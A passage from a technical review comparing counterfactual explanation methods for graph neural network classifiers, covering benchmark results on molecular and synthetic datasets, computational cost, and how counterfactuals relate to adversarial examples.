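GDCE-I can change atom and bond types and add or delete bonds. This is useful on the Benzene dataset, whose 11,964 molecules are labelled by whether they contain a benzene ring, a ring of six carbon atoms. To remove the ring, a method that edits only edges has to break or rewire it. GDCE-I can instead replace one carbon with nitrogen, turning benzene into pyridine, a common ring in drugs. Nitrogen forms one bond fewer than carbon, so the hydrogen on that carbon disappears, and the rest of the molecule stays the same. The reverse edit turns pyridine into benzene.

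With a classifier that uses bond types, GDCE-I flipped 94.8 per cent of the labels, and 74.9 per cent of these flips involved no added or deleted edges. Bechtoldt and Bender also checked whether the benzene ring had appeared or disappeared in the valid molecules. It had in 86.4 per cent of them, including every case where the task was to remove a ring. The errors were therefore all molecules that the classifier wrongly labelled as containing a benzene ring, although it had labelled every test molecule correctly. However, only about 29 per cent of the inputs led to a valid molecule, so this check leaves out most of the counterfactuals. The data partly explain this, since 11 per cent of the original molecules also fail the validity test.

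On Mutagenicity, Bechtoldt and Bender looked at 116 molecules with a nitro group on a benzene ring, all of which the classifier labelled mutagenic. GDCE-I flipped the label for 115 of them. In one example it replaced the nitro group's nitrogen with sulphur, and in another it moved the group from the ring to another part of the molecule. It altered the ring or the nitro group in 93 per cent of the counterfactuals, which Bechtoldt and Bender take as evidence that it recognises the pattern.

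Random edits could do almost as well. In the main test on this dataset, GDCE-I changed 11 per cent of the atoms and made edge edits equal in number to 34 per cent of the original edges. If half of those edge edits were deletions and all the changes were random, they would alter at least one of the pattern's nine atoms or nine bonds about 93 per cent of the time. The Benzene check is more convincing because it tests whether the ring is gone.

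In both datasets, only about 1 per cent or less of the bonds that stayed in place changed type. Knowing the types still helps, because every bond that GDCE-I adds has one, unlike those added by C2Explainer and XPlore. GDCE-I can replace or detach an atom but cannot add one because, as Ninniri and colleagues note, the number of nodes cannot change during denoising.

### Training and sampling cost

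GDCE-I needs a separate diffusion model for each dataset, and Bechtoldt and Bender give no running times. The closest published figures are for FreeGress. On a single data-centre graphics card, it took up to 12 hours to train on 133,000 very small molecules and about five days on ZINC-250k. Training on Mutagenicity should be much faster because it has only 2,377 training molecules.

Memory can also limit the method. Another dataset, TWITTER, represents tweets as graphs with words as nodes. Its 1,323 different words required too much memory for the denoising network, so Bechtoldt and Bender kept only the 238 most common ones.

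Sampling is slower than a single draw because every guided step runs the network twice, once with the label and once without. With the 500 noise steps that FreeGress uses, recording the noise for one graph would take 1,000 runs of the network. If the search then tried every noise level up to the median of 51, the replays would add 2,652 runs. The version with new noise records nothing and would need only 132 runs to reach its median of 11.

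GDCE-I makes few demands on the classifier itself. It needs one label for each training graph and one for each candidate, but no gradients.

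## How do the methods compare when tested under the same conditions?

Most results so far come from papers that introduced a method, and each paper chose its own classifiers, datasets and baselines. Two studies from 2026 each tested several methods on the same datasets and classifiers. In August, Bechtoldt and Bender compared their own method, GDCE-I, with five others. In September, Villia and colleagues compared generative methods with mask methods and a brute-force search. The two studies share no datasets and only two methods, CF² and D4Explainer, and their results for D4Explainer differ widely.

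### The September study

Villia and colleagues tested graph classification on four synthetic datasets with planted motifs and three real ones: BBBP, Graph-Twitter and Graph-SST5. They retrained every method on the same split of the data, ran everything on one workstation and counted only edge edits.

The study includes two comparators from outside the five families. GIST, which Prenkaj and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts from a graph across the decision boundary and works back towards the input. It adapts style transfer from image editing, treating the graph's spectrum as the style to preserve. GCFExplainer, the random-walk method that served as a baseline for GCFX, looks for a few counterfactuals that cover a whole dataset, so its results are only a reference point. The exhaustive search is the one from the first section, which tries up to two deletions and two additions.

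Each cell of the table gives validity, the average number of edits and the average probability drop.

| Method | BA-2Motifs | BA-3Motifs | BBBP | Graph-Twitter | Graph-SST5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 79%, 5.1, 0.94 | 68%, 12.9, 0.85 | 22%, 2.1, 0.44 | 1%, 1.6, 0.11 | 6%, 2.2, 0.11 |
| RSGG-CE | 96%, 8.5, 0.78 | 76%, 8.4, 0.78 | 34%, 4.7, 0.12 | 38%, 7.9, 0.12 | 45%, 8.7, 0.08 |
| D4Explainer | 88%, 36.7, 0.73 | 100%, 8.4, 0.87 | 90%, 10.5, 0.85 | 82%, 8.2, 0.69 | 86%, 9.0, 0.56 |
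| GIST | 57%, 29.6, 0.55 | 70%, 31.4, 0.59 | 38%, 28.0, 0.29 | 79%, 32.4, 0.46 | 80%, 25.7, 0.42 |
| GCFExplainer | 100%, 4.3, 0.83 | 100%, 1.0, 0.72 | 100%, 16.8, 0.32 | 100%, 18.3, 0.21 | 100%, 17.2, 0.14 |
| Exhaustive search | 100%, 1.0, 0.82 | 100%, 1.3, 0.69 | 65%, 1.6, 0.39 | 44%, 1.4, 0.19 | 54%, 1.4, 0.16 |
| DR-CFGNN | 87%, 1.5, 0.94 | 90%, 1.7, 0.85 | 81%, 3.0, 0.57 | 42%, 4.5, 0.20 | 48%, 3.6, 0.15 |

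The last row comes from the earlier paper by Villia and colleagues and shows the basic version of their own method, DR-CFGNN. The September study doesn't include DR-CFGNN, but its graph-classification figures for the other methods are the same as the earlier paper's baseline figures.

Among the learned methods that explain one graph at a time, D4Explainer has the highest validity on all three real datasets, but it makes many edits. On BBBP it averages 10.5 edits, equal to 41 per cent of the bonds in an average molecule, which has about 25. On Graph-SST5 its edits equal 48 per cent of the average graph's edges. On every dataset, GIST makes more edits than the average graph has edges.

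The exhaustive search found many small counterfactuals that the learned methods missed. It found a counterfactual with at most four edits for 65 per cent of the BBBP molecules, and the true share may be higher because the search ran out of time on some of the others. RSGG-CE, which has no such limit on its edits, found a counterfactual of any size for only 34 per cent.

The probability drop also indicates how sure the classifier was about the molecules each method flipped. BBBP has two classes, so a flipped molecule ends with a probability below 0.5 for its original label. RSGG-CE's average drop of 0.12 therefore means that this probability averaged less than 0.62 before the edits, so RSGG-CE mostly flipped molecules that the classifier was already unsure about. D4Explainer's average drop of 0.85 means that the probability averaged at least 0.85 before the edits and at most 0.15 after them.

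A variant of BA-2Motifs also shows the limits of deleting edges. In a third of its graphs, the motif lacks one edge, and these graphs form an additional class. D4Explainer flipped every label with a single edit, since deleting an edge makes a complete motif incomplete and adding one does the reverse. CF² flipped 49 per cent. It can only delete edges, so it has no natural way to move graphs with incomplete motifs into the other two classes.

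### How the study counts edits

The sizes in the table favour methods that return several counterfactuals per graph, because Villia and colleagues select the best one. On BBBP, D4Explainer's first counterfactual had 19.0 edits on average, against 10.5 for its best. Selecting the best instead of the first also lowers GCFExplainer's average, from 35.0 to 16.8 on BBBP and from 30.1 to 4.3 on BA-2Motifs. RSGG-CE, CF² and GIST return only one counterfactual per graph, so they can't benefit from this selection.

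The exhaustive search does not always find the smallest possible number of edits. On BA-3Motifs, GCFExplainer and the search both succeeded on every graph, but GCFExplainer averaged exactly one edit and the search averaged 1.27. The search may have tried some pairs of deletions before all the single additions, or the two methods may count edits differently.

Villia and colleagues gave D4Explainer's counterfactual loss a weight of 0.5, whereas the original experiments used 0.005 on BBBP. The hundredfold larger weight pushes the network much harder to change the label and leaves it freer to alter the graph, which probably contributed to D4Explainer's high validity and large edits.

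### Whether the same graph gets the same explanation

The earlier paper by Villia and colleagues also tested whether explanations stay similar when a little noise is added to the graph. They added or removed 4 per cent of a graph's edges and disturbed the features of 4 per cent of its nodes, which usually meant one edge or node. On BBBP they only removed edges. They kept a change only if the prediction stayed the same. They then explained the graph again and divided the number of edits that appeared in both explanations by the number that appeared in at least one.

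| Method | BA-2Motifs | BBBP | Graph-SST5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| RSGG-CE | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GIST | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| GCFExplainer | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| DR-CFGNN | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

RSGG-CE produces almost entirely different edits when it is rerun on the noisy graph. Its sampler draws edges at random, so two runs on an unchanged graph would also differ, and the test cannot show how much of the difference comes from the noise. Either way, a user who runs RSGG-CE once gets one of many explanations it could have produced. GCFExplainer scores high because it matches every input to the same small set of counterfactuals.

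### Training and running time

The methods differ far more in cost than in validity. The table gives times in seconds.

| Method | BBBP: training | BBBP: per graph | Graph-SST5: training | Graph-SST5: per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | None | 1.6 | None | 1.4 |
| RSGG-CE | 1.3 | 0.59 | 14 | 0.13 |
| D4Explainer | 19,360 | 6.9 | 110,569 | 7.1 |
| GIST | 209 | 0.11 | 24,098 | 0.24 |
| GCFExplainer | None | 11.4 | None | 1.6 |
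| Exhaustive search | None | 43.4 | None | 46.5 |
| DR-CFGNN | 80 | 61.5 | 316 | 63.3 |

Villia and colleagues list training times for CF² and GCFExplainer as well, but these seem to be total running times, because dividing each by the method's time per graph gives the same number of graphs for both methods on each dataset. The times per graph for DR-CFGNN include its factual explainer, SubgraphX, which accounts for about 90% of that time.

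D4Explainer trained for almost 31 hours on Graph-SST5, compared with 14 seconds for RSGG-CE. Part of the gap arises because D4Explainer went through the training data 800 times and RSGG-CE 30 times. The RSGG-CE figure is also hard to believe. With 8,544 training graphs in batches of four, 30 passes would take about 64,000 updates. Finishing in 14 seconds would allow about 0.2 milliseconds for each update of a pair of neural networks, so the recorded time may cover only part of the training. But even if RSGG-CE needed a hundred times as long, D4Explainer would still be 76 times slower to train.

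The BBBP and Graph-SST5 test sets are therefore too small for D4Explainer to make up for its training time. On BBBP, it takes 36.5 seconds less per molecule than the exhaustive search, so it would need to explain 530 molecules, and the test set has 205. On Graph-SST5, it would need to explain about 2,800 sentences, and the test set has 2,210. However, D4Explainer finds counterfactuals for many graphs on which the search fails.

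### CF-GNNExplainer still does well on nodes

For node classification, Villia and colleagues compared three methods on four datasets. Each cell again lists validity, the average number of edits and the probability drop.

| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer | CF² | D4Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 100%, 1.1, 0.49 | 69%, 22.9, 0.79 | 53%, 34.9, 1.00 |
| Tree-Cycles | 39%, 1.0, 0.98 | 35%, 4.7, 0.95 | 100%, 1.3, 0.20 |
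| Cora | 100%, 2.7, 0.14 | 4%, 1.2, 0.02 | No result |
| PubMed | 100%, 2.3, 0.47 | 88%, 6.6, no result | No result |

CF-GNNExplainer, the oldest of the three, found a counterfactual for every node on three datasets, deleting fewer than three edges on average. It took 1 to 2.5 seconds per node. Deletion suits this task because a node's label often depends on a handful of neighbours, so cutting one or two edges removes much of the evidence for it. On Tree-Cycles, CF-GNNExplainer did not find a counterfactual for every node, but D4Explainer, which can also add edges, did.

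Validity was quite different in earlier tests. Lucic and colleagues reported 61 per cent on BA-Shapes, and Zhang and colleagues reported 26 per cent on Cora. One reason may be that the Cora classifier in this comparison was less confident than the one Zhang and colleagues used, which made its predictions easier to flip. A label that is no longer the top prediction has a probability below 0.5, so the average drop of 0.14 on Cora means that the original probability averaged less than 0.64.

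### The August test

Bechtoldt and Bender trained one GCN-type classifier per dataset and used it for all six methods. On Mutagenicity, Benzene and TWITTER they ran each method five times on 100 graphs. On PROTEINS, whose graphs represent enzymes and other proteins, they ran it once on all 174 test graphs. Each cell of the table gives validity and edge sparsity, the share of edges left unchanged.

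| Method | Mutagenicity | Benzene | PROTEINS | TWITTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 0.622, 0.396 | 0.566, 0.391 | 0.759, 0.523 | 0.194, 0.213 |
| C2Explainer | 0.688, 0.000 | 0.666, 0.910 | 0.431, 0.365 | 0.054, 0.313 |
| XPlore | 0.922, 0.613 | 0.670, 0.780 | 0.805, 0.875 | 0.142, 0.621 |
| UCExplainer | 0.158, 1.000 | 0.202, 1.000 | 0.241, 1.000 | 0.532, 1.000 |
| D4Explainer | 0.138, 0.597 | 0.290, 0.597 | 0.132, 0.832 | 0.000, none |
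| GDCE-I | 0.970, 0.657 | 0.888, 0.915 | 0.851, 0.762 | 0.996, 0.957 |

GDCE-I has the highest validity on every dataset. However, its developers designed the test, chose the datasets and trained the shared classifier, so the result needs independent confirmation. Some of the leads are also small. On PROTEINS, GDCE-I produced valid counterfactuals for only eight more graphs than XPlore, and XPlore changed fewer edges.

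GDCE-I has its widest lead on TWITTER because it can replace one word of a tweet with another. UCExplainer, the only other method whose word changes survive the scoring, comes second. GDCE-I's edge sparsity of 0.957 makes its edits look tiny, but it replaced half of the words. The graphs average about four words, so that usually means two replacements, which may still turn the tweet into a different statement. UCExplainer's perfect edge sparsity is misleading in the same way, since it changed a quarter of the atoms on Mutagenicity.

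The test includes no synthetic datasets with planted motifs. Bechtoldt and Bender do not expect GDCE-I to suit such datasets, because a model of realistic graphs offers no advantage there and still has to be trained.

### Changing only the classifier

Bechtoldt and Bender also measured how much the shared classifier affected the scores. They reran each baseline on Mutagenicity with the classifier from its own paper, keeping the data, random seeds and scoring the same. The last two columns give the number of edges added or deleted as a share of the original number.

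| Method | Validity, own classifier | Validity, shared classifier | Edges changed, own | Edges changed, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2Explainer | 0.984 | 0.688 | 8% | 139% |
| CF² | 0.820 | 0.622 | 60% | 60% |
| D4Explainer | 0.296 | 0.154 | 43% | 38% |
| GDCE-I | 0.908 | 0.970 | 34% | 34% |

(The text of the paper gives 0.154 for D4Explainer with the shared classifier and the main results give 0.138.)

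GDCE-I overtakes C2Explainer when both are tested on the same classifier. When each method uses its own classifier, C2Explainer flips more labels than GDCE-I and changes a quarter as many edges. With the shared classifier, C2Explainer flips far fewer labels and makes more edge edits than the molecule has bonds. GDCE-I gains six points from the shared classifier and UCExplainer also gains, while the three baselines in the table lose between 14 and 30. The ranking with separate classifiers is unfair because the methods are not tested on the same model, but the ranking with a shared classifier depends on which one was trained for the comparison.

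The choice of classifier also affects GDCE-I. When Bechtoldt and Bender switched to a classifier that takes bond types as input, GDCE-I's validity on Mutagenicity fell from 0.970 to 0.770, a larger change than any in the table except C2Explainer's. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate, at 80.6 and 81.3 per cent. On Benzene, the same switch raised GDCE-I's validity from 0.888 to 0.948.

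### Why the two studies disagree about D4Explainer

D4Explainer flipped 90 per cent of BBBP molecules in September and 14 per cent of Mutagenicity molecules in August. The different datasets and classifiers cannot fully explain this gap. In the original D4Explainer paper, the area under the validity curve on Mutagenicity was 0.765. This area is an average over several limits on the number of edits, so validity must have reached at least 76.5 per cent at some limit. Bechtoldt and Bender got 29.6 per cent on the same dataset with that paper's classifier. Switching to the shared classifier lowered validity by another 14 points.

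Differences in scoring probably explain much of the first gap. According to Bechtoldt and Bender, D4Explainer checks for a flip on a graph whose edges have weights between 0 and 1. As with COMBINEX, such a flip can disappear once a threshold restores the edges to full weight, and the August test counts only the flips that remain. Villia and colleagues do not describe such a conversion, so some of D4Explainer's flips in the September study may have occurred on weighted graphs.

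D4Explainer also took longer in September, at about seven seconds per graph compared with 0.03 seconds in its original paper, so it must have tried many candidates for each graph. Villia and colleagues count a success if any candidate flips the label.

*Beyond Edge Deletion* reports a third test, in which D4Explainer flipped the labels of only 21 per cent of BBBP molecules. The size of its edits suggests that it deleted every edge. On Tree-Cycles, MUTAG and BBBP, the amount of change is almost exactly what deleting every edge would produce. On the Fingerprint dataset, D4Explainer, CF² and CF-GNNExplainer have the same validity, 24.52 per cent, and the same amount of change, as they would if all three returned graphs with no edges. If D4Explainer did delete every edge on BBBP, the 21 per cent is just the share of molecules whose label changes when all their bonds are removed.

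### Older tests of reinforcement learning and autoencoders

Neither 2026 study includes a reinforcement-learning agent or a variational autoencoder, so the main independent evidence on MEG and CLEAR comes from the earlier survey of graph counterfactuals discussed in the first section. The survey ran both methods on the April 2023 version of GRETEL, an open-source framework for testing such methods.

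On Tree-Cycles, MEG and CLEAR each changed the classifier's label for 53 per cent of the graphs, which is the share of trees in the data. Randomly choosing 15 per cent of all node pairs and switching whether each pair is connected changed the label for 58 per cent. Returning the most similar real graph with the other label always worked and took 50 edits on average, against 80 for CLEAR and 160 for MEG. The classifier in this test was a hand-written rule that checks for cycles. This puts CLEAR at a disadvantage because it trains on gradients, which the rule doesn't supply.

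The GRETEL comparison and two of the later tests all use BBBP, so the same methods can be followed across all three. Each cell gives validity and the approximate number of edits.

| Method | GRETEL, 2023 | *Beyond Edge Deletion*, March 2026 | Villia and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | 51%, 269 | Not tested | Not tested |
| CLEAR | 87%, 27,056 | 23%, 2,600 | Not tested |
| CF² | 85%, 26 | 25%, 26 | 22%, 2 |
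| RSGG-CE | Not tested | 23%, 13 | 34%, 5 |
| D4Explainer | Not tested | 21%, 26 | 90%, 10 |
| XPlore | Not tested | 82%, 111 | Not tested |
| Random edits | 85%, 31 | 20%, 3 | Not tested |

CF² has a validity of 85 per cent in the first test and 22 per cent in the last. In 2023 it made an average of 25.7 edits to molecules with an average of 26 bonds, so it deleted nearly the whole molecule. Random edits of a similar size flipped just as many labels. The high validity is therefore due more to that classifier, whose predictions almost any heavy damage to a molecule could flip, than to CF².

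CLEAR's 27,056 edits far exceed the 276 pairs of atoms in an average molecule, so it must have returned much larger graphs than it received. Because BBBP is a fairly large dataset, the survey trained CLEAR for only five passes through the data, compared with 600 on Tree-Cycles, which it suggests hurt the results. CLEAR also took 213 seconds per molecule, whereas its own paper reports 0.01 seconds on other data.

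More training did not make CLEAR competitive elsewhere. *Beyond Edge Deletion* tested it on 18 datasets. RSGG-CE had higher validity on 15 of them and tied with CLEAR on two. CLEAR's validity was highest on TRIANGLES, whose labels count the triangles in a graph, at 90 per cent. It found no counterfactuals on three datasets.

### The methods side by side

The table below combines results from the two 2026 studies. Results marked "GRETEL" or "own paper" come from other tests, so they are not directly comparable with the rest of their column. "Edges changed" is the number of edges added or deleted, divided by the original number of edges.

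| Method | Edits allowed | Access to the classifier | BBBP, September: validity, edits | Mutagenicity, August: validity, edges changed | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | Delete edges | Gradients | Not tested | Not tested | 1 to 2.5 s per node |
| CF² | Delete edges, mask features | Gradients | 22%, 2.1 | 62%, 60% | 1.6 s |
| RCExplainer | Delete edges | Internal representations | Not tested | Not tested | 0.01 s after training (own paper) |
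| C2Explainer | Add and delete edges, change features | Gradients | Not tested | 69%, 139% | Not tested |
| XPlore | Add and delete edges, rescale features | Gradients | 82%, 111 (own paper) | 92%, 39% | Not tested |
| UCExplainer | Change edges, atom types and bond types | Gradients | Not tested | 16%, 0% | Not tested |
| DR-CFGNN | Add and delete edges | Predictions | 81%, 3.0 (own paper) | Not tested | 61 s, plus 80 s of training |
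| MEG | Change atoms and bonds within valence rules | Predictions and embeddings | 51%, 269 (GRETEL) | Not tested | 91 s (GRETEL) |
| InduCE | Add and delete edges near a node | Predictions | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| CLEAR | Add and delete edges, change features | Gradients during training | 87%, 27,056 (GRETEL) | Not tested | 213 s (GRETEL) |
| RSGG-CE | Add and delete edges | Labels | 34%, 4.7 | Not tested | 0.6 s, plus 1.3 s of training |
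| D4Explainer | Add and delete edges | Gradients during training | 90%, 10.5 | 14%, 40% | 6.9 s, plus 5.4 hours of training |
| ICExplainer | Add and delete edges | Gradients during training | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GDCE-I | Change edges, atom types and bond types | Labels | Not tested | 97%, 34% | Not tested |
| Exhaustive search | Up to two deletions and two additions | Labels | 65%, 1.6 | Not tested | 43 s |

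## Do these counterfactuals explain the classifier or only fool it?

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that a classifier gets wrong, such as an image of a turtle that it labels as a rifle. Attackers search for such inputs much as the methods above search for counterfactuals. A high flip rate therefore doesn't show whether a method has found what the classifier relies on or only a change that fools it.

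### The same search under two names

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, notes that searches for counterfactual explanations and for adversarial examples can minimise the same loss, with one term for the distance from the input and one for the desired label. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning in 2017, called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for the two tasks are equivalent, and derive upper bounds on the distance between their results.

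Many researchers distinguish explanations from attacks by their purpose, since an explanation is meant to show people the change and an attack is meant to hide it. Freiesleben gives the example of a rejected loan applicant. If the bank tells her that another 5,000 euros of salary and one fewer loan would have been enough, it has explained its decision. If she gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has, she has tricked the system. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that explanations and attacks are formally equivalent and differ only in meaning, because people can make sense of a change in salary but not of a change in thousands of pixel values. A chemist can make sense of a deleted bond, so on this view even a classifier's error on an edited molecule could count as an explanation.

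Freiesleben objects that the same altered input can serve either purpose, and proposes a definition that doesn't depend on the user's aims. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may have a right or wrong label but must be as close to the input as possible. A classifier that never made a mistake would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. This definition is easy to apply to Tree-Cycles, where anyone can check whether a node belongs to a ring, but much harder to apply to an edited molecule that nobody has made or tested.

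The search for the nearest input with a different label often finds one that the classifier has mislabeled. Freiesleben explains why this happens with images. Realistic images fill a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and those of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with another label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's labels are unreliable on such inputs. The same reasoning fits graphs, since 25 numbered nodes can form $2^{300}$ graphs and the BA-2Motifs dataset has only 1,000.

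Bechtoldt and Bender require a counterfactual to be both realistic and robust, meaning that most graphs similar to it should also have the new label. Without robustness, the edit may have reached a small region where the classifier behaves oddly, and such regions exist even among realistic graphs.

An edit that produces an unrealistic graph can still show how the classifier behaves. Freiesleben distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the real-world process behind the data, and an edit can change the model's output without any corresponding change in the world. For example, the Tree-Cycles classifier labeled some nodes as part of a ring after all their edges were removed. A developer would want to know about this fault, but it is little evidence of which edges mattered before they were removed.

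### Attack methods as competitors

In December 2025, Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues published *Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence*, an experimental comparison of CF-GNNExplainer, CF², RCExplainer, CLEAR and GCFExplainer. They reran the five methods and averaged the results of three runs. They also ran two established attacks: Nettack, designed to flip the label of a single node, and Meta Attack, designed to reduce a classifier's overall performance.

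Each attack was compared with the explainers in only one experiment. Mohammadi and colleagues compared Nettack with CF² and CF-GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes. Nettack normally both adds and deletes edges, but to make the comparison fair, they restricted it to deleting edges within three steps of the node. With few deletions, Nettack flipped more labels than the counterfactual methods. Meta Attack was compared with GCFExplainer on Mutagenicity, where GCFExplainer covered more of the molecules with smaller changes.

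The paper plots these two comparisons as curves and gives exact numbers only for the counterfactual methods. The next table shows these methods' validity and average number of deletions for node classification.

| Method | BA-Shapes | Tree-Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 61%, 2.39 | 79%, 2.09 |
| CF², counterfactual loss only | 72%, 7.76 | 100%, 3.60 |
| CF², both losses | 73%, 5.70 | 100%, 6.56 |

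The CF-GNNExplainer figures match those in its original paper to two decimal places. Three new runs would be unlikely to do so, so this row may repeat the published results. In the reruns, CF²'s validity varied between 58 and 90 per cent, depending on the classifier's performance and how the data were prepared. CLEAR reached 91 per cent on IMDB-M, compared with the published 96, but ran out of memory on Mutagenicity.

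Nettack's result shows that a high flip rate with few edits cannot distinguish an explanation from an attack. It doesn't show that explanation and attack methods find the same edges, because Mohammadi and colleagues did not check how many of Nettack's deletions fell inside the planted houses. If a deletion breaks a house, the node's true label arguably changes too, so the flip would not be an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition. The Mutagenicity result is weaker evidence, since GCFExplainer's selection step maximises coverage and Meta Attack has a different goal.

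Zhang and colleagues deliberately use the overlap in ATEX-CF by taking candidate edges from an attack. Testing more than whether the prediction flips is especially important for such a method.

### Asking a second classifier

Bechtoldt and Bender also measure surrogate agreement, the share of flips that carry over to a second, separately trained classifier. A flip that depends on chance features of the first classifier's weights should seldom carry over to the second. The table shows their results on Mutagenicity. All figures except agreement are shares of the input molecules.

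| Method | Flips the first | Flips both | Agreement | Flips both and is a valid molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 62.2% | 51.0% | 82.0% | 50.8% |
| C2Explainer | 68.8% | 55.8% | 81.1% | 0.2% |
| XPlore | 92.2% | 58.6% | 63.5% | 5.0% |
| UCExplainer | 15.8% | 14.8% | 93.7% | 8.8% |
| D4Explainer | 13.8% | 13.2% | 95.7% | 12.0% |
| GDCE-I | 97.0% | 88.6% | 91.3% | 74.4% |

XPlore comes close to GDCE-I on the first measure, but more than a third of its flips don't carry over. On TWITTER its agreement falls to 58 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for GDCE-I.

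D4Explainer has the highest agreement in the table, although it flips both classifiers for only 13 molecules in 100. On Benzene its agreement is 100 per cent, but it flipped only 29 per cent of the labels. A method can get high agreement by succeeding only on easy inputs. Suppose 20 of 100 molecules are so close to both classifiers' decision boundaries that almost any edit flips both. A method that flips only these 20 has an agreement of 100 per cent. Another method flips the same 20 and 60 harder ones, and 45 of the harder flips also work on the second classifier. Its agreement is only $65/80=81$ per cent, even though it found 45 more counterfactuals that flip both classifiers. The share of all inputs for which a method flips both classifiers is therefore a better basis for ranking methods.

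That share is also flawed, because the published formula counts a success whenever the second classifier gives the edited graph the desired label, even if it already gave the original graph that label. If the two classifiers disagreed about 10 of 100 graphs before editing, up to 10 successes could come from graphs on which the second classifier never changed its prediction.

Agreement between classifiers is also doubtful evidence that an explanation is faithful to the first one. Freiesleben points out that adversarial examples often transfer between models trained for the same task, and that those farther past the decision boundary transfer better. Attackers exploit this by building an attack on a substitute model and using it against the real one. Two classifiers can also share a bias. Bechtoldt and Bender cite a finding that 87 per cent of molecules with a nitro group on a benzene ring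 are mutagens, but their main classifier labels 94.6 per cent of such molecules as mutagens. A second classifier that also gives the nitro group too much weight will confirm flips caused by removing the group, even when the molecule's true label stays the same.

The test can also reject a faithful explanation. Suppose the first classifier has wrongly learned to count chlorine atoms and the second has learned to detect nitro groups. Removing a chlorine atom then flips only the first classifier's prediction. The test would give this counterfactual no credit, although it reveals the first classifier's reliance on chlorine, an error the developer needs to know about.

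How often this happens depends on how the second classifier was trained. If it was trained on the first one's predictions, it would probably learn the chlorine rule too, and disagreement would mostly point to smaller accidents. If it was trained on the true labels, it might not learn the rule. Bechtoldt and Bender describe the second classifier as "distilled independently" from the first, which could mean either.

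Testing their robustness requirement directly would avoid the problem, because it would not involve a second classifier. One could make small, realistic changes to the counterfactual and count how often the first classifier keeps the new label.

### Is the counterfactual a possible molecule?

The last column of the table adds a test of chemical validity. RDKit, a standard chemistry program, checks whether the atoms' valences and bond types are compatible. The column appears to count only molecules that also flip both classifiers, since Bechtoldt and Bender describe GDCE-I's 74.4 per cent that way in their conclusion.

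C2Explainer, XPlore and D4Explainer add bonds without a type, which count as single bonds here. Single bonds make up 81 per cent of the bonds in Mutagenicity and 56 per cent in Benzene. Even under this lenient rule, only about one in twelve of the XPlore counterfactuals that flip both classifiers is a valid molecule, and almost none of C2Explainer's are. The Mutagenicity graphs include hydrogen atoms as nodes, so most atoms have no free valence and one added bond can make the molecule invalid.

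CF² does much better because deleting bonds never uses up valence. Nearly all of its counterfactuals that flip both classifiers pass the check, but disconnected fragments can pass too. CF² deletes about 60 per cent of the bonds, which would leave a typical molecule of 30 atoms and 31 bonds with about 12 bonds. Connecting 30 atoms takes at least 29, so a typical CF² result must be disconnected.

CF²'s edits flipped both classifiers on 55 per cent of the Benzene inputs, and its surrogate agreement was 97 per cent, but none of the edited graphs was a valid molecule. RDKit rejects incomplete aromatic rings, and deleting some of a ring's bonds is likely to leave an incomplete ring. Agreement between classifiers is therefore not evidence that a counterfactual is realistic. GDCE-I flipped both classifiers on 36 per cent of the Benzene inputs, out of a possible 89 per cent.

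The classifier can still mislabel a valid molecule. To address this, *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates the model's uncertainty about each counterfactual and discards the most uncertain ones. Its experiments suggest that the remaining counterfactuals reflect the real properties of molecules more reliably. This filter helps a chemist who wants to learn about molecules, but it could discard the cases that show a developer where the model fails.

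### Do the edits touch the planted motif?

On synthetic graphs, the planted motif can replace a second classifier. In their comparative study, Villia and colleagues measure motif proximity, the share of edits that touch the motif. The table includes the variant of BA-2Motifs with incomplete motifs, and BA-4Motifs, which adds two kinds of clique (groups of nodes all joined to one another).

| Method | BA-2Motifs | With incomplete motifs | BA-3Motifs | BA-4Motifs |
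|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| CF² | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| D4Explainer | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| GCFExplainer | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| RSGG-CE | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| GIST | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

The study doesn't compare these scores with what random edits would achieve. A BA-2Motifs graph has 25 nodes, five of them in the motif. If an edit counts as touching the motif when at least one end of the edge is in the motif, about 25 per cent of random deletions and 38 per cent of random additions would touch it. RSGG-CE and GIST score about the same as random edits would, and D4Explainer scores only slightly higher. CF² scores well above chance and has the highest or nearly the highest score on all four datasets, though it failed to flip between a fifth and a half of the labels.

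The exhaustive search gives the clearest evidence of fooling. On BA-2Motifs it flipped the classifier's prediction for every graph with a single edit, so a score of 0.60 means that the edit did not touch the motif in about 40 of the 100 test graphs. Unless the edit built a new five-node ring elsewhere, the graph's true label stayed the same and the classifier made an error. Most of these 40 counterfactuals are therefore adversarial examples by Freiesleben's definition, even though they have perfect validity and the smallest possible size. They also show that the classifier does not rely on the motif alone.

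For node classification, CF-GNNExplainer scored 0.64 on BA-Shapes and 0.59 on Tree-Cycles. CF² scored 0.52 and 0.98, and D4Explainer 0.64 and 0.72.

### Are all the edits necessary?

Villia and colleagues also test for redundant edits. They apply subsets of the edits to the original graph and compute minimality, the share of subsets that leave the label unchanged. A score of 1 means that only the full set flips the label.

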